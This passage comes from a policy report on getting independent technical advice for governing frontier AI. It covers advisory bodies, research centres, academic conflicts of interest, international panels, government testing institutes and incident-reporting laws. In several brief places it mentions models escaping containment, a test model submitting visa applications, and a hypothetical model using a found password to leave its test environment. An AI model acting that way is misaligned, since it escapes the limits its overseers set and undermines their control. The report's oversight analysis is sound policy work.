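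An advisory group can be independent of its sponsor and still lack current knowledge. In 2016, the Pentagon could not have shown JASON the best AI experiments, because companies were doing them. If the government asked JASON to study AI again, it should help the group get access to unreleased models and briefings from company staff. JASON should choose the briefers itself and update the study every year.

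### The rules for FFRDCs

JASON's members have other full-time jobs, so the group can't test every new model. An FFRDC could, because it has permanent staff. Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* sets out the main rules:

- The centre must meet a special long-term need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well.
- The agency should keep a long relationship with it, so that it can attract good people and stay up to date.
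- It gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data.
- It should not use that access to compete with private companies.
- It must act in the public interest, be free from organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

Federally funded research centres work under renewable contracts of up to five years, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same one since 1964, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). Twelve agencies sponsor the 41 centres, which did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024. The centres are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring.

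The rules for federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) require the organisation to be free from conflicts but don't cover its employees' shares. Section 208, the criminal law on officials' financial interests, covers government employees and generally doesn't apply to a contractor's staff. An FFRDC could therefore hire an engineer with $1 million of OpenAI shares and let them test OpenAI's models, unless its own policy or its agreement with the sponsor forbade it. An AI centre should have to apply rules on its staff's financial interests that are at least as strict as the government's.

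The other gap is in access to data. An FFRDC can see proprietary data that its sponsor or the sponsor's suppliers provide, but the rules don't require a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The centre would need the developer's agreement or a new law to get one.

### Cost and dependence on sponsors

Congress has worried about FFRDCs' costs for decades. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee reported that weak financial controls had contributed to the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. In 2004 safety and security failures shut Los Alamos National Laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. But three think tanks complained in a 2013 report that the Energy Department was micromanaging its laboratories and slowing routine decisions. Such delays would also be a problem for an AI centre, because it would have to react to new models within days.

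Others object that FFRDCs get work without competing for it. The Professional Services Council argues that private companies can now do much of the engineering work as well or better. The council has a stake in the matter because it represents companies that would like those contracts, but a 1997 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, also found the lack of competition unjustified for much of the work.

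The most serious concern about using an FFRDC for advice on AI is that it depends on its sponsor. It has little reason to please AI companies, since it doesn't need their money, but it has good reason to please the agency that renews its contract. In 2019 Congress's audit office found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centres had proper conflict-of-interest policies. This is reassuring about ties to industry, but it doesn't show how often the centres tell the department it is wrong.

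### What existing centres do on AI

Several FFRDCs and their parent organisations already work on AI, though mostly not on testing frontier models:

- **MITRE** runs the National Cybersecurity FFRDC for NIST on a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It concentrates on security rather than on testing models in general.
- **The Software Engineering Institute** at Carnegie Mellon University has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. It knows a lot about building AI systems, but its work is mainly for the Defense Department.
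- **Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley**, two of the Energy Department's national laboratories, use AI mostly to speed up scientific research.
- **RAND**, which runs centres for the Defense and Homeland Security departments, has studied how to protect model weights from theft and whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Philanthropic grants pay for some of its AI research.

Most of these descriptions come from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The paper proposes a new centre, which gives the Federation a reason to stress what the existing ones lack. The budgets cover all of each centre's work, not just AI.

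### Proposals for an AI centre

That proposal would create a National AI Laboratory, an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department. The laboratory would test models, develop standards and advise on export controls. Commerce is a convenient sponsor because Congress has banned new Defense Department FFRDCs every year since 1993.

The federation's 2026 fellowship announcement describes a different plan, in which existing centres would check models under Executive Order 14409. The candidates are Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, the Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. A developer would give one of them access to a model under confidentiality terms. The centre would run the government's classified tests on it in an isolated environment and report whether it exceeded each threshold. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

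The federation has also published a plan for a much larger CAISI inside government, Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It gives rough costs for all three:

| Option | Cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Defense Department centres | $30–75 million in the first year, then $20–50 million a year | They depend on the department that includes the NSA |
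| New FFRDC, small version | A few tens of millions of dollars a year | About 18 months to set up; can't cover everything Commerce needs |
| New FFRDC, full version | Perhaps $130 million a year, judging by the Software Engineering Institute | About 18 months to set up |
| Much larger CAISI | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | Federal pay and hiring rules |

Using existing centres would be quickest, because they already have contracts, secure buildings and cleared staff. The federation argues that they would have no stake in the results. They don't depend on the developers for money, but all four are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that found the NSA's test badly designed would have to tell its own sponsor. Congress also caps the staff time that the department can buy from its FFRDCs, so AI testing might displace other work unless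 Congress raised the cap.

A new centre at Commerce would be more independent of the NSA, but 18 months is a long time in AI. The agency must also show that its own experts can judge the centre's work. The federation suggests that CAISI could do this. But CAISI would have to grow as well, because it is small and the government's shortage of expertise is part of the reason for a new centre.

ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Says US Government Should Invest in AI Research Grand Challenges* reports that MITRE has also called for investment in "federal frontier labs". MITRE knows a great deal about running federally funded research centres and would be an obvious candidate to run a new one, so it might benefit if the government took its advice.

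### What the centre would need

Most importantly, the new centre would need access to models before release, including versions without safeguards, and to the results of the company's own tests. CAISI gets some access through voluntary agreements. Commerce could try to extend these to the centre, but a developer could refuse or withdraw. Without access, the centre would have to wait for each release and could be as badly informed about the next model as JASON was in 2016.

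Computing power is less of an obstacle for a centre that studies finished AI models than for one that trains its own. The federation estimates that training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while experiments on finished models need millions of dollars of computing a year. A centre that only ran such experiments would gain practical skill in testing models but not in training them.

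Pay would be harder. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, according to the federation, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC can pay more than the government, but only if its budget allows. The Software Engineering Institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which has to cover buildings and equipment as well as salaries. If experienced AI researchers cost $500,000 each a year, 60 of them would cost $30 million, which could be the whole budget of the small version. The centre would do better to hire a few excellent people than to match the institute's size.

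The federation hopes the freedom to publish will partly make up for the gap in pay, and says many top company researchers have sought university jobs at much lower salaries for this reason. Publication would also let outside experts catch the centre's mistakes. But the FFRDC rules require disclosure only to the sponsor, and the plan for existing centres would produce classified reports. The NNSA's blacked-out summary shows that a sponsor can withhold even unclassified findings. The centre's agreement should therefore let it publish unclassified results after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless the sponsor gives written reasons for removing particular passages.

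## Academic and nonprofit advisers and who pays them

Most of the outside experts who could catch a testing centre's mistakes work for universities or nonprofits. Officials often think of them as independent because no AI company employs them, but an adviser can depend on a company in at least four ways:

- **Employment.** A company pays the adviser a salary or consulting fees.
- **Funding.** A company, or somebody who owns part of one, pays for the adviser's research. Any shares the adviser owns belong here too.
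- **Access.** The adviser's work needs models, data or computing power that a company could withhold.
- **Future career.** The adviser hopes to work for a company later.

An adviser can be independent in one way and dependent in another:

| Adviser | Employment | Funding | Access | Future career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who works one day a week at Google | Dependent | Often dependent | Often dependent | Dependent |
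| Tenured professor with a Google grant | Independent | Dependent | Varies | Mostly independent |
| Doctoral student with a public grant who studies OpenAI's models and wants a job there | Independent | Independent | Dependent | Dependent |
| Nonprofit tester who takes no company money but needs models before release | Independent | Independent | Dependent | Varies |
| Statistician who checks published test methods | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |

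The statistician does best but knows nothing about unreleased models. Advisers can refuse a company's money and still give good advice, but refusing access usually makes their advice worse. It is better to give them access that the company can't withdraw, which normally requires a law.

Academic advisers' career ties to AI companies are easy to overlook. In Stanford HAI's 2024 figures, almost two thirds of new AI PhDs went into industry, so doctoral students who advise governments are often advising on the conduct of likely employers. A professor who would never leave a university may still want the companies to keep hiring their students.

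### How much academics depend on the companies

A large majority of computer science professors at four leading universities had at some point worked for a large technology company or received its funding or awards, according to a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla cited in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The study covered only those four universities, and the finding does not distinguish a small award ten years ago from a large grant today.

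Joint appointments seem much rarer, at least across science as a whole. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of 22 million articles, which found that in every discipline, at most 4.6% of authors who listed several affiliations listed both a university and a company. The rate in AI could be higher, and articles show only the affiliations that authors choose to list.

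*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measures funding by combining authors' affiliations with the funding statements in their acknowledgements. Other researchers cited papers funded by large technology companies more often. Companies may pick researchers who are already prominent, so this finding doesn't establish that the funding made the papers better or worse. The funded papers also tended to cite each other and to cite recent work, so an official who consults three professors with company funding may hear about much the same research from all three.

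Funding statements also miss a lot. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know that they should declare payments and shares, but they are less consistent about declaring past funding, collaborations and special access to data. *Pitfalls* argues against a paper calling for evidence-based AI rules, and reports that five of the paper's 17 authors did not disclose ties to companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. Anyone could have looked up their jobs, but an official reading the paper might not have thought to.

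Reliance on company models is the hardest of these ties to count, because academics rarely report it as a conflict. Suppose a professor uses $50,000 of free credits from a chatbot's developer to study how the chatbot responds to dangerous requests. No money changes hands, but the developer could end the project by withdrawing the credits or the model. Open-weight models reduce this problem because researchers can keep their own copies, but researchers can learn little from them about what OpenAI will release next.

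### Three international panels

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of published research, after its 2023 AI safety summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on drafts of the first edition, but the chair and the writers decided its content. The report lists contributors' institutions, so readers can see where they work but not what shares they own or what grants they have received in the past. Because it reviews published work, officials can't learn much from it about what developers haven't published.

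The EU and the UN each appointed a scientific panel in 2026, with very different rules:

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60, for two years | 40, for three years |
| Current company staff | Barred if they work for an AI provider | No published ban; some members come from the private sector |
| Shares | Members declare large stakes, and officials decide what to do about them | No published limit |
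| Public declarations of interest | Yes, for each member | None as of July 2026 |
| Members with company ties | At least three used to work for frontier developers | No official count |
| Unpublished company information | Can ask the European Commission to demand it | No power to demand it |

The EU panel helps the AI Office enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. An earlier draft would have barred any conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The change was probably sensible, because the draft could have excluded most people with practical skill.

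The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to declare, on an attached form, their jobs, consulting and research support over the past five years and the interests of close relatives. They also had to declare any stake worth more than €10,000, or carrying at least 5% of the votes, in a relevant company. A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate, but officials can reject them or keep them out of particular tasks and votes.

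A former engineer with $1 million of OpenAI shares could therefore join the panel if the Commission agreed, whereas an American official with the same shares would commit a crime by working on a decision about OpenAI. The Commission should require members to sell large stakes in frontier developers, or at least keep them out of every task that affects those companies.

Most members are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The three who used to work for AI developers are Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton (OpenAI) and Karl Tuyls (Google DeepMind). They should understand how such companies operate, but Brundage, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and can't know much about its current models.

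The EU panel's main advantage is its legal route to company information. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from a developer. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and can refuse. Members may also test models for the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so the panel's help would be useful.

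The panel has already suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Confidentiality could still cause trouble because only the member leading a task and the colleagues assigned to it, normally two, may see the documents a developer hands over. A formal alert that a model poses a risk across the EU needs a majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, and at least 28 of those might have to come from people who hadn't seen the documents.

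The UN panel has much weaker safeguards. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), names independence as a guiding principle, but governments couldn't agree on detailed operating rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a stricter design, which would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee. Four working groups of 15 to 20 technical experts would have worked alongside the committee. Excluding people with industry ties would have protected the committee from company influence, but it would also have deprived it of company staff's up-to-date knowledge.

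The UN panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gave no amounts or conditions for this funding. They say this isn't evidence of capture, but want the panel to publish every member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does. Their criticism is more credible because Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

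Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that in September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties may be weak, but the UN could show this more easily if it had published declarations from the start.

The panels are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. They don't doubt these members' integrity, and the emphasis may be right. But a government that gets the same warning from all three panels should not count it as three separate opinions.

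### Philanthropists who invest in AI companies

A nonprofit can refuse money from AI companies and still take it from people who own part of one. The best-known American dispute over such funding is about Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has paid for a lot of AI policy work, including fellowships that place technical experts in government.

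Senator Ted Cruz complained about such arrangements to several federal agencies in 2024. He argued that the fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", and named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were using the fellows to influence policy from inside the government.

Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained in 2026 describe one case. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and joined the White House in March 2021. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help write AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124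 million in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked Matheny for comment through RAND, which he now runs, but printed no reply.

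The documents show a chain of connections, but no sign that Moskovitz told anyone what to do. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his White House work. The foundation started funding CSET about two years before Anthropic raised any money, so it can't originally have done so to protect that investment. But Buchanan's reply doesn't fully answer Cruz, because someone can follow every ethics rule and still owe their place in the field to a funder who liked their views.

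Cruz's complaint combines two concerns that need different safeguards. One is that a funder could make money from the policies its grantees support, which selling the investment would fix. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Selling the shares would be better, and should be easier now that Anthropic is publicly traded.

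A funder's outlook can also skew the advice legislators get. A philanthropist with no AI shares might pay only for experts who think AI could cause a catastrophe, or only for experts who think regulation is the greater danger. If one such person funded 30 of the 40 AI fellows in Congress, legislators would hear one outlook far more than the others, even if every fellow was honest. Selling shares would not fix this, but Congress could pay for some fellowships itself, recruit people who disagree with each other, and let officials rather than funders decide where the fellows work.

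Critics often fail to separate advisers' financial interests from their agreement with a company's views. Crozier (2026) reports in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. An ally who owns shares in Anthropic has a financial interest, while one who only agrees with the company does not. Officials could check whether these organisations also support rules that would cost Anthropic money.

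### What outside advisers do well

Academics can often improve a test without knowing anything secret. In the earlier example, a model took over a water pump controller in three attempts out of ten. A statistician could point out that, with so few attempts, the model's true success rate might be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Officials would then know to ask for 100 more attempts before deciding whether the model was a moderate or a severe risk.

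Outsiders are also good critics, because they can embarrass a company or an agency without losing their jobs. Tucker and colleagues needed only the published UN report to notice that it warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on developers' figures.

Universities also hold knowledge built up over decades of research. Tran and colleagues found that universities' public comments to US agencies cite far more research than businesses' comments do. Someone who has studied drug trials for 20 years knows how a company can run a test flawlessly but measure the wrong thing, and could look for the same trick in an AI developer's safety report.

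These advisers give much weaker advice about current models. The UN panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026), and developers will probably have released several new models by then. In June 2026, a professor could have told the White House whether OpenAI had tested GPT 5.6 properly only if somebody had shown them the tests. Governments should pay a few outside academics to review developers' raw test results before a release, under confidentiality terms that still let them publish criticism of the methods.

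## Building technical expertise inside government

Somebody in government has to choose those academics, get the test results to them and decide what to do about their criticism. An agency with no technical staff would need the companies' help even for that.

### What permanent staff can do

Permanent staff can test models themselves. ABC News compares this with car safety, where US government researchers run crash tests with dummies, publish the data and set national safety standards. Outside advisers can explain how to design a model test, but most have other jobs and can't run one whenever a company finishes a new model.

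People who run tests also get better at judging what companies tell them. A developer might report that its model failed to break into a practice network in 50 attempts. An experienced tester would ask how long each attempt lasted, which tools the model had, and whether the company had switched off the safeguards. If the company stopped every attempt after ten minutes, the 50 failures would be very weak evidence that the model couldn't break in with more time.

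Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. A presidential memo in June 2026 ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. An official who has tested models will know to ask the supplier for notice of every update, the right to retest after each one, and copies of the logs, while an official without that experience is more likely to sign the supplier's standard contract.

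Permanent staff can also compare this year's models with last year's. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The institute could tell that the gap had narrowed only because it had kept the results of similar tests from the year before.

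New York State has chosen a looser arrangement. Its Center for AI Responsibility and Research will draw on more than 80 researchers, who will stay at their universities and institutes and share a state supercomputer, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026). This gives the state far more specialists than it could hire, but they answer to their employers, and the state can't count on any of them to drop other work when a developer reports an incident.

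### The British, American and European bodies

The main government testing bodies differ greatly in size and powers:

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Slightly over 20 in 2025, with departures since | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Budget | About $80 million a year, with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
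| Pay | Up to about £145,000 for researchers, in 2025 adverts | Up to about $197,000, the usual federal cap | European Commission pay scales |
| Hiring | Can add technical allowances to civil service salaries | Can skip some competitive hiring steps for AI jobs | Mostly fixed-term contracts, normally for EU citizens |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Legal power to demand it, mainly useful once a model is on the EU market |
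| Published work | Results for named models, trend reports, research papers | Assessments of Chinese models and technical guidance | Mostly guidelines and a code of practice |

Top pay is almost the same at the British and American bodies. £145,000 was about $195,000 at the exchange rate of late October 2026. That salary is more competitive in London than in San Francisco, but the two bodies differ more in how many people they can afford to employ.

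The difference will probably grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts at $161 million. If spread over four years, for example, it would be about $40 million a year, or four times CAISI's whole budget.

AISI has many more people than the EU AI Office's small evaluation unit but, unlike the EU, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. AISI also relies heavily on a few senior figures. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September, when she stepped back from full-time work for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains a part-time adviser and vice-chair, but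 the government had to replace her in two important jobs at once.

### CAISI's year without a permanent head

CAISI's experience in 2026 is a good test of whether experts inside government are independent. In April the Commerce Department appointed Chris Fall as director, days after choosing and then dropping Collin Burns. Fall resigned three months later. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director.

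ABC News reported that there was still no permanent head on 8 November. If Fall's appointment was always temporary, Commerce had three months to find a successor before he left and about three more afterwards. A director who also runs NIST can't give much time to a centre with a few dozen staff at most.

Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. The Information reported both developments, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official told The Information that coordination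 problems with Commerce had made the move necessary.

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources for all these accounts are anonymous, but they include former officials and people in the White House and at Commerce, and their accounts are consistent. There is no public evidence so far that the White House has changed any of the centre's findings.

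Critics quoted by ABC News fear that it could, perhaps to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They have a point, because test results are useless if they never reach the people who decide whether to restrict a model. But this is a reason for a formal reporting line, because if staff answer to the White House informally, outsiders can't tell who approved a report or asked for changes to it.

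### Independence from companies and from politicians

Government testers with no company ties can still have a boss who wants a particular answer. The criminal law on conflicts of interest covers CAISI's staff, but it doesn't protect them from a White House that dislikes their results.

Government researchers can be free from political interference and still depend on AI developers. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The lab won't regulate either company, but ministers who wanted to restrict OpenAI's next model would know that their laboratory relied on the company's products.

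AISI isn't legally independent of politicians either. It is a directorate of the science department, so ministers can change its priorities, as they did in 2025 when they renamed it and moved its focus towards security. The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also wants to promote the European AI industry.

Some political control is right. Elected leaders should decide how much risk the public will bear for the sake of better medicines or a stronger economy. They shouldn't decide how often a model broke into a practice network. A legislature could protect the findings without taking the decisions away from politicians:

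- It could give the director a fixed term, so that firing one early would at least attract attention.
- It could require the centre to publish unclassified results within a set time.
- It could make the centre keep a record of every change that officials outside it request, and let legislators see the record.

None of this would reduce the influence of companies, just as making testers sell their shares would not reduce the influence of politicians.

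### The task force and the Pentagon's committee

On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

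Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. The task force should report on AI's risks and opportunities by then, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Part of its job is to prevent too much regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

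None of the task force's four leaders is an AI researcher, so they will need other people's knowledge. They asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. But the council's members include David Sacks and leaders of technology companies, so the task force, though close to the president, will get some of its main evidence from people with a stake in the industry.

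The administration is also divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to base rules on "a static set of knowledge". This is a fair objection to detailed legislation, but also a good argument for permanent technical staff, who could revise the rules as models change.

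The defence policy law for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of the other members are senior officers and officials. The committee must plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. It must also consider how people could override such systems and what America's adversaries are building, according to DefenseScoop's report on the final bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

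The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, less than two weeks before the task force's deadline. Both groups can use technical expertise, but neither will create much of it. If both ask CAISI for help, its small staff will have to contribute to two major reports at once while testing new models.

### Laws that make companies supply information

An official doesn't need to find a talkative engineer to learn about a serious incident if the law makes the company report it. Several recent laws impose duties of this kind:

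| Law | What developers must provide | Who receives it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable for these models since August 2026) | Documents and access to models on demand; reports of serious incidents | The European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
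| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety frameworks; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | The state | Not compared here |

The EU's powers are the strongest. The Commission can demand a developer's records and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of revenue, whereas a $1 million fine in New York would be 0.002%. California's law is unusual because it covers models that a company uses internally and may never release, which outsiders would otherwise know almost nothing about.

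These duties still leave gaps, because a company reports an incident only after noticing it and deciding that it meets the legal definition. Engineers' doubts about a test, or an odd result that harmed nobody, usually won't qualify. Officials will need to talk to current and former staff to learn about those.

Illinois' audits could fill part of the gap, because an auditor can look for problems that the company hasn't reported. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

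The federal government relies more on promises. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is now building a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

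But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. A company that reports late can't know what penalty it will face, if any. Anthropic also has a particular reason to be wary of a reporting system run by the Pentagon, because the two have been in a legal dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models.

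According to Curi, Kupor and other officials think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can work nearly as well as government oversight because of their consequences under securities law. A listed company that hid a bad audit from investors could face expensive lawsuits. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled, so a company could tell them that its model was dangerous and still release it.

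### Making sense of what companies send

Imagine that a developer reports that its model obtained a password during a test and used it to leave the test environment, and that engineers have now fixed the settings. Officials would need to know whether the model stumbled on the password or searched for it, whether it did anything similar in other tests, and whether the new settings would stop a more capable model. To find out, they would need:

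- **Raw records.** A company's summary may leave out the important part. But reading the records takes time. At five minutes each, 20,000 records of a model's attempts would take one person about a year.
- **The exact version and settings.** A model can behave very differently with other instructions, tools or safeguards.
- **Results from other developers.** Officials can't tell whether a failure is unusual if they have seen only one company's models.
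- **Secure computers.** Staff have to repeat the test somewhere the model can't escape from.
- **Engineers who must answer questions.** The people who ran the test will know things that nobody wrote down.

Staff could use AI models to read most of the records, but the best models come from the companies under review. Staff could reduce this problem by using a competitor's model or an open-weight one, and by checking a random sample of the records themselves.

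In the United States, most of the agencies with legal rights to information about AI lack the skill to interpret it. California's incident reports go to an office that mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and New York's will go to a regulator of banks and insurers. At the federal level, CAISI has experienced testers but no legal right to the reports. New York could let researchers at its new centre examine the reports in confidence. California could make a similar agreement with CAISI, though developers might then worry about what the White House would see.

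### Pay, departures and withdrawn access

Companies can outbid a government for almost any individual, but a government needs only dozens of people to build a technical team. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind even though companies pay senior researchers far more than it does. Governments can also train their own testers.

Staff also leave, sometimes for the companies they used to test. Large teams cope with these departures much better than small ones. If a fifth of a 100-person team left each year, 64 of the original members would still be there after two years. At the same rate, a 20-person team would have about 13 left, and might have lost its only member who understood biological risks.

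Short appointments increase turnover. The June executive order on AI told the personnel office to expand the US Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. These recruits could be very useful, but if they serve the Tech Force's usual two-year terms, an agency that relied on them would have to replace about half its team every year. Agencies should use them to support permanent staff.

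A more serious objection is that companies can withdraw voluntary access. They have reasons to cooperate, since a good result is useful publicity and a refusal would make officials suspicious. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put their top models through the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews, according to Curi. But a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result, which is when the government most needs the test. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften their criticism to get access to the next model.

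Congress could solve this by giving CAISI a legal right to test frontier models before release. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, but a duty to allow tests does not amount to licensing, because a company could still release its model whatever the results, unless officials had some other legal power to stop it.

### What a team of 100 would cost

The table gives a rough annual budget for an American team of 100. The salaries and other costs are assumptions, chosen to be high enough to attract some people from frontier developers:

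| Item | People | Salary | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers who lead the testing | 10 | $400,000 | $4.0 million |
| Engineers who build and run tests | 40 | $250,000 | $10.0 million |
| Specialists in hacking, biology and other risks | 20 | $200,000 | $4.0 million |
| Security and computing engineers | 15 | $200,000 | $3.0 million |
| Lawyers, contract specialists and managers | 15 | $140,000 | $2.1 million |
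| Pensions, insurance and other staff costs, at 35% of salaries | | | $8.1 million |
| Computing and use of models | | | $20.0 million |
| Secure offices and equipment | | | $8.0 million |
| Outside reviewers | | | $5.0 million |
| **Total** | **100** | | **$64.2 million** |

This is more than six times CAISI's current budget but less than AISI's. It is also slightly below $67 million a year, the Federation of American Scientists' lowest estimate for running a much larger CAISI.

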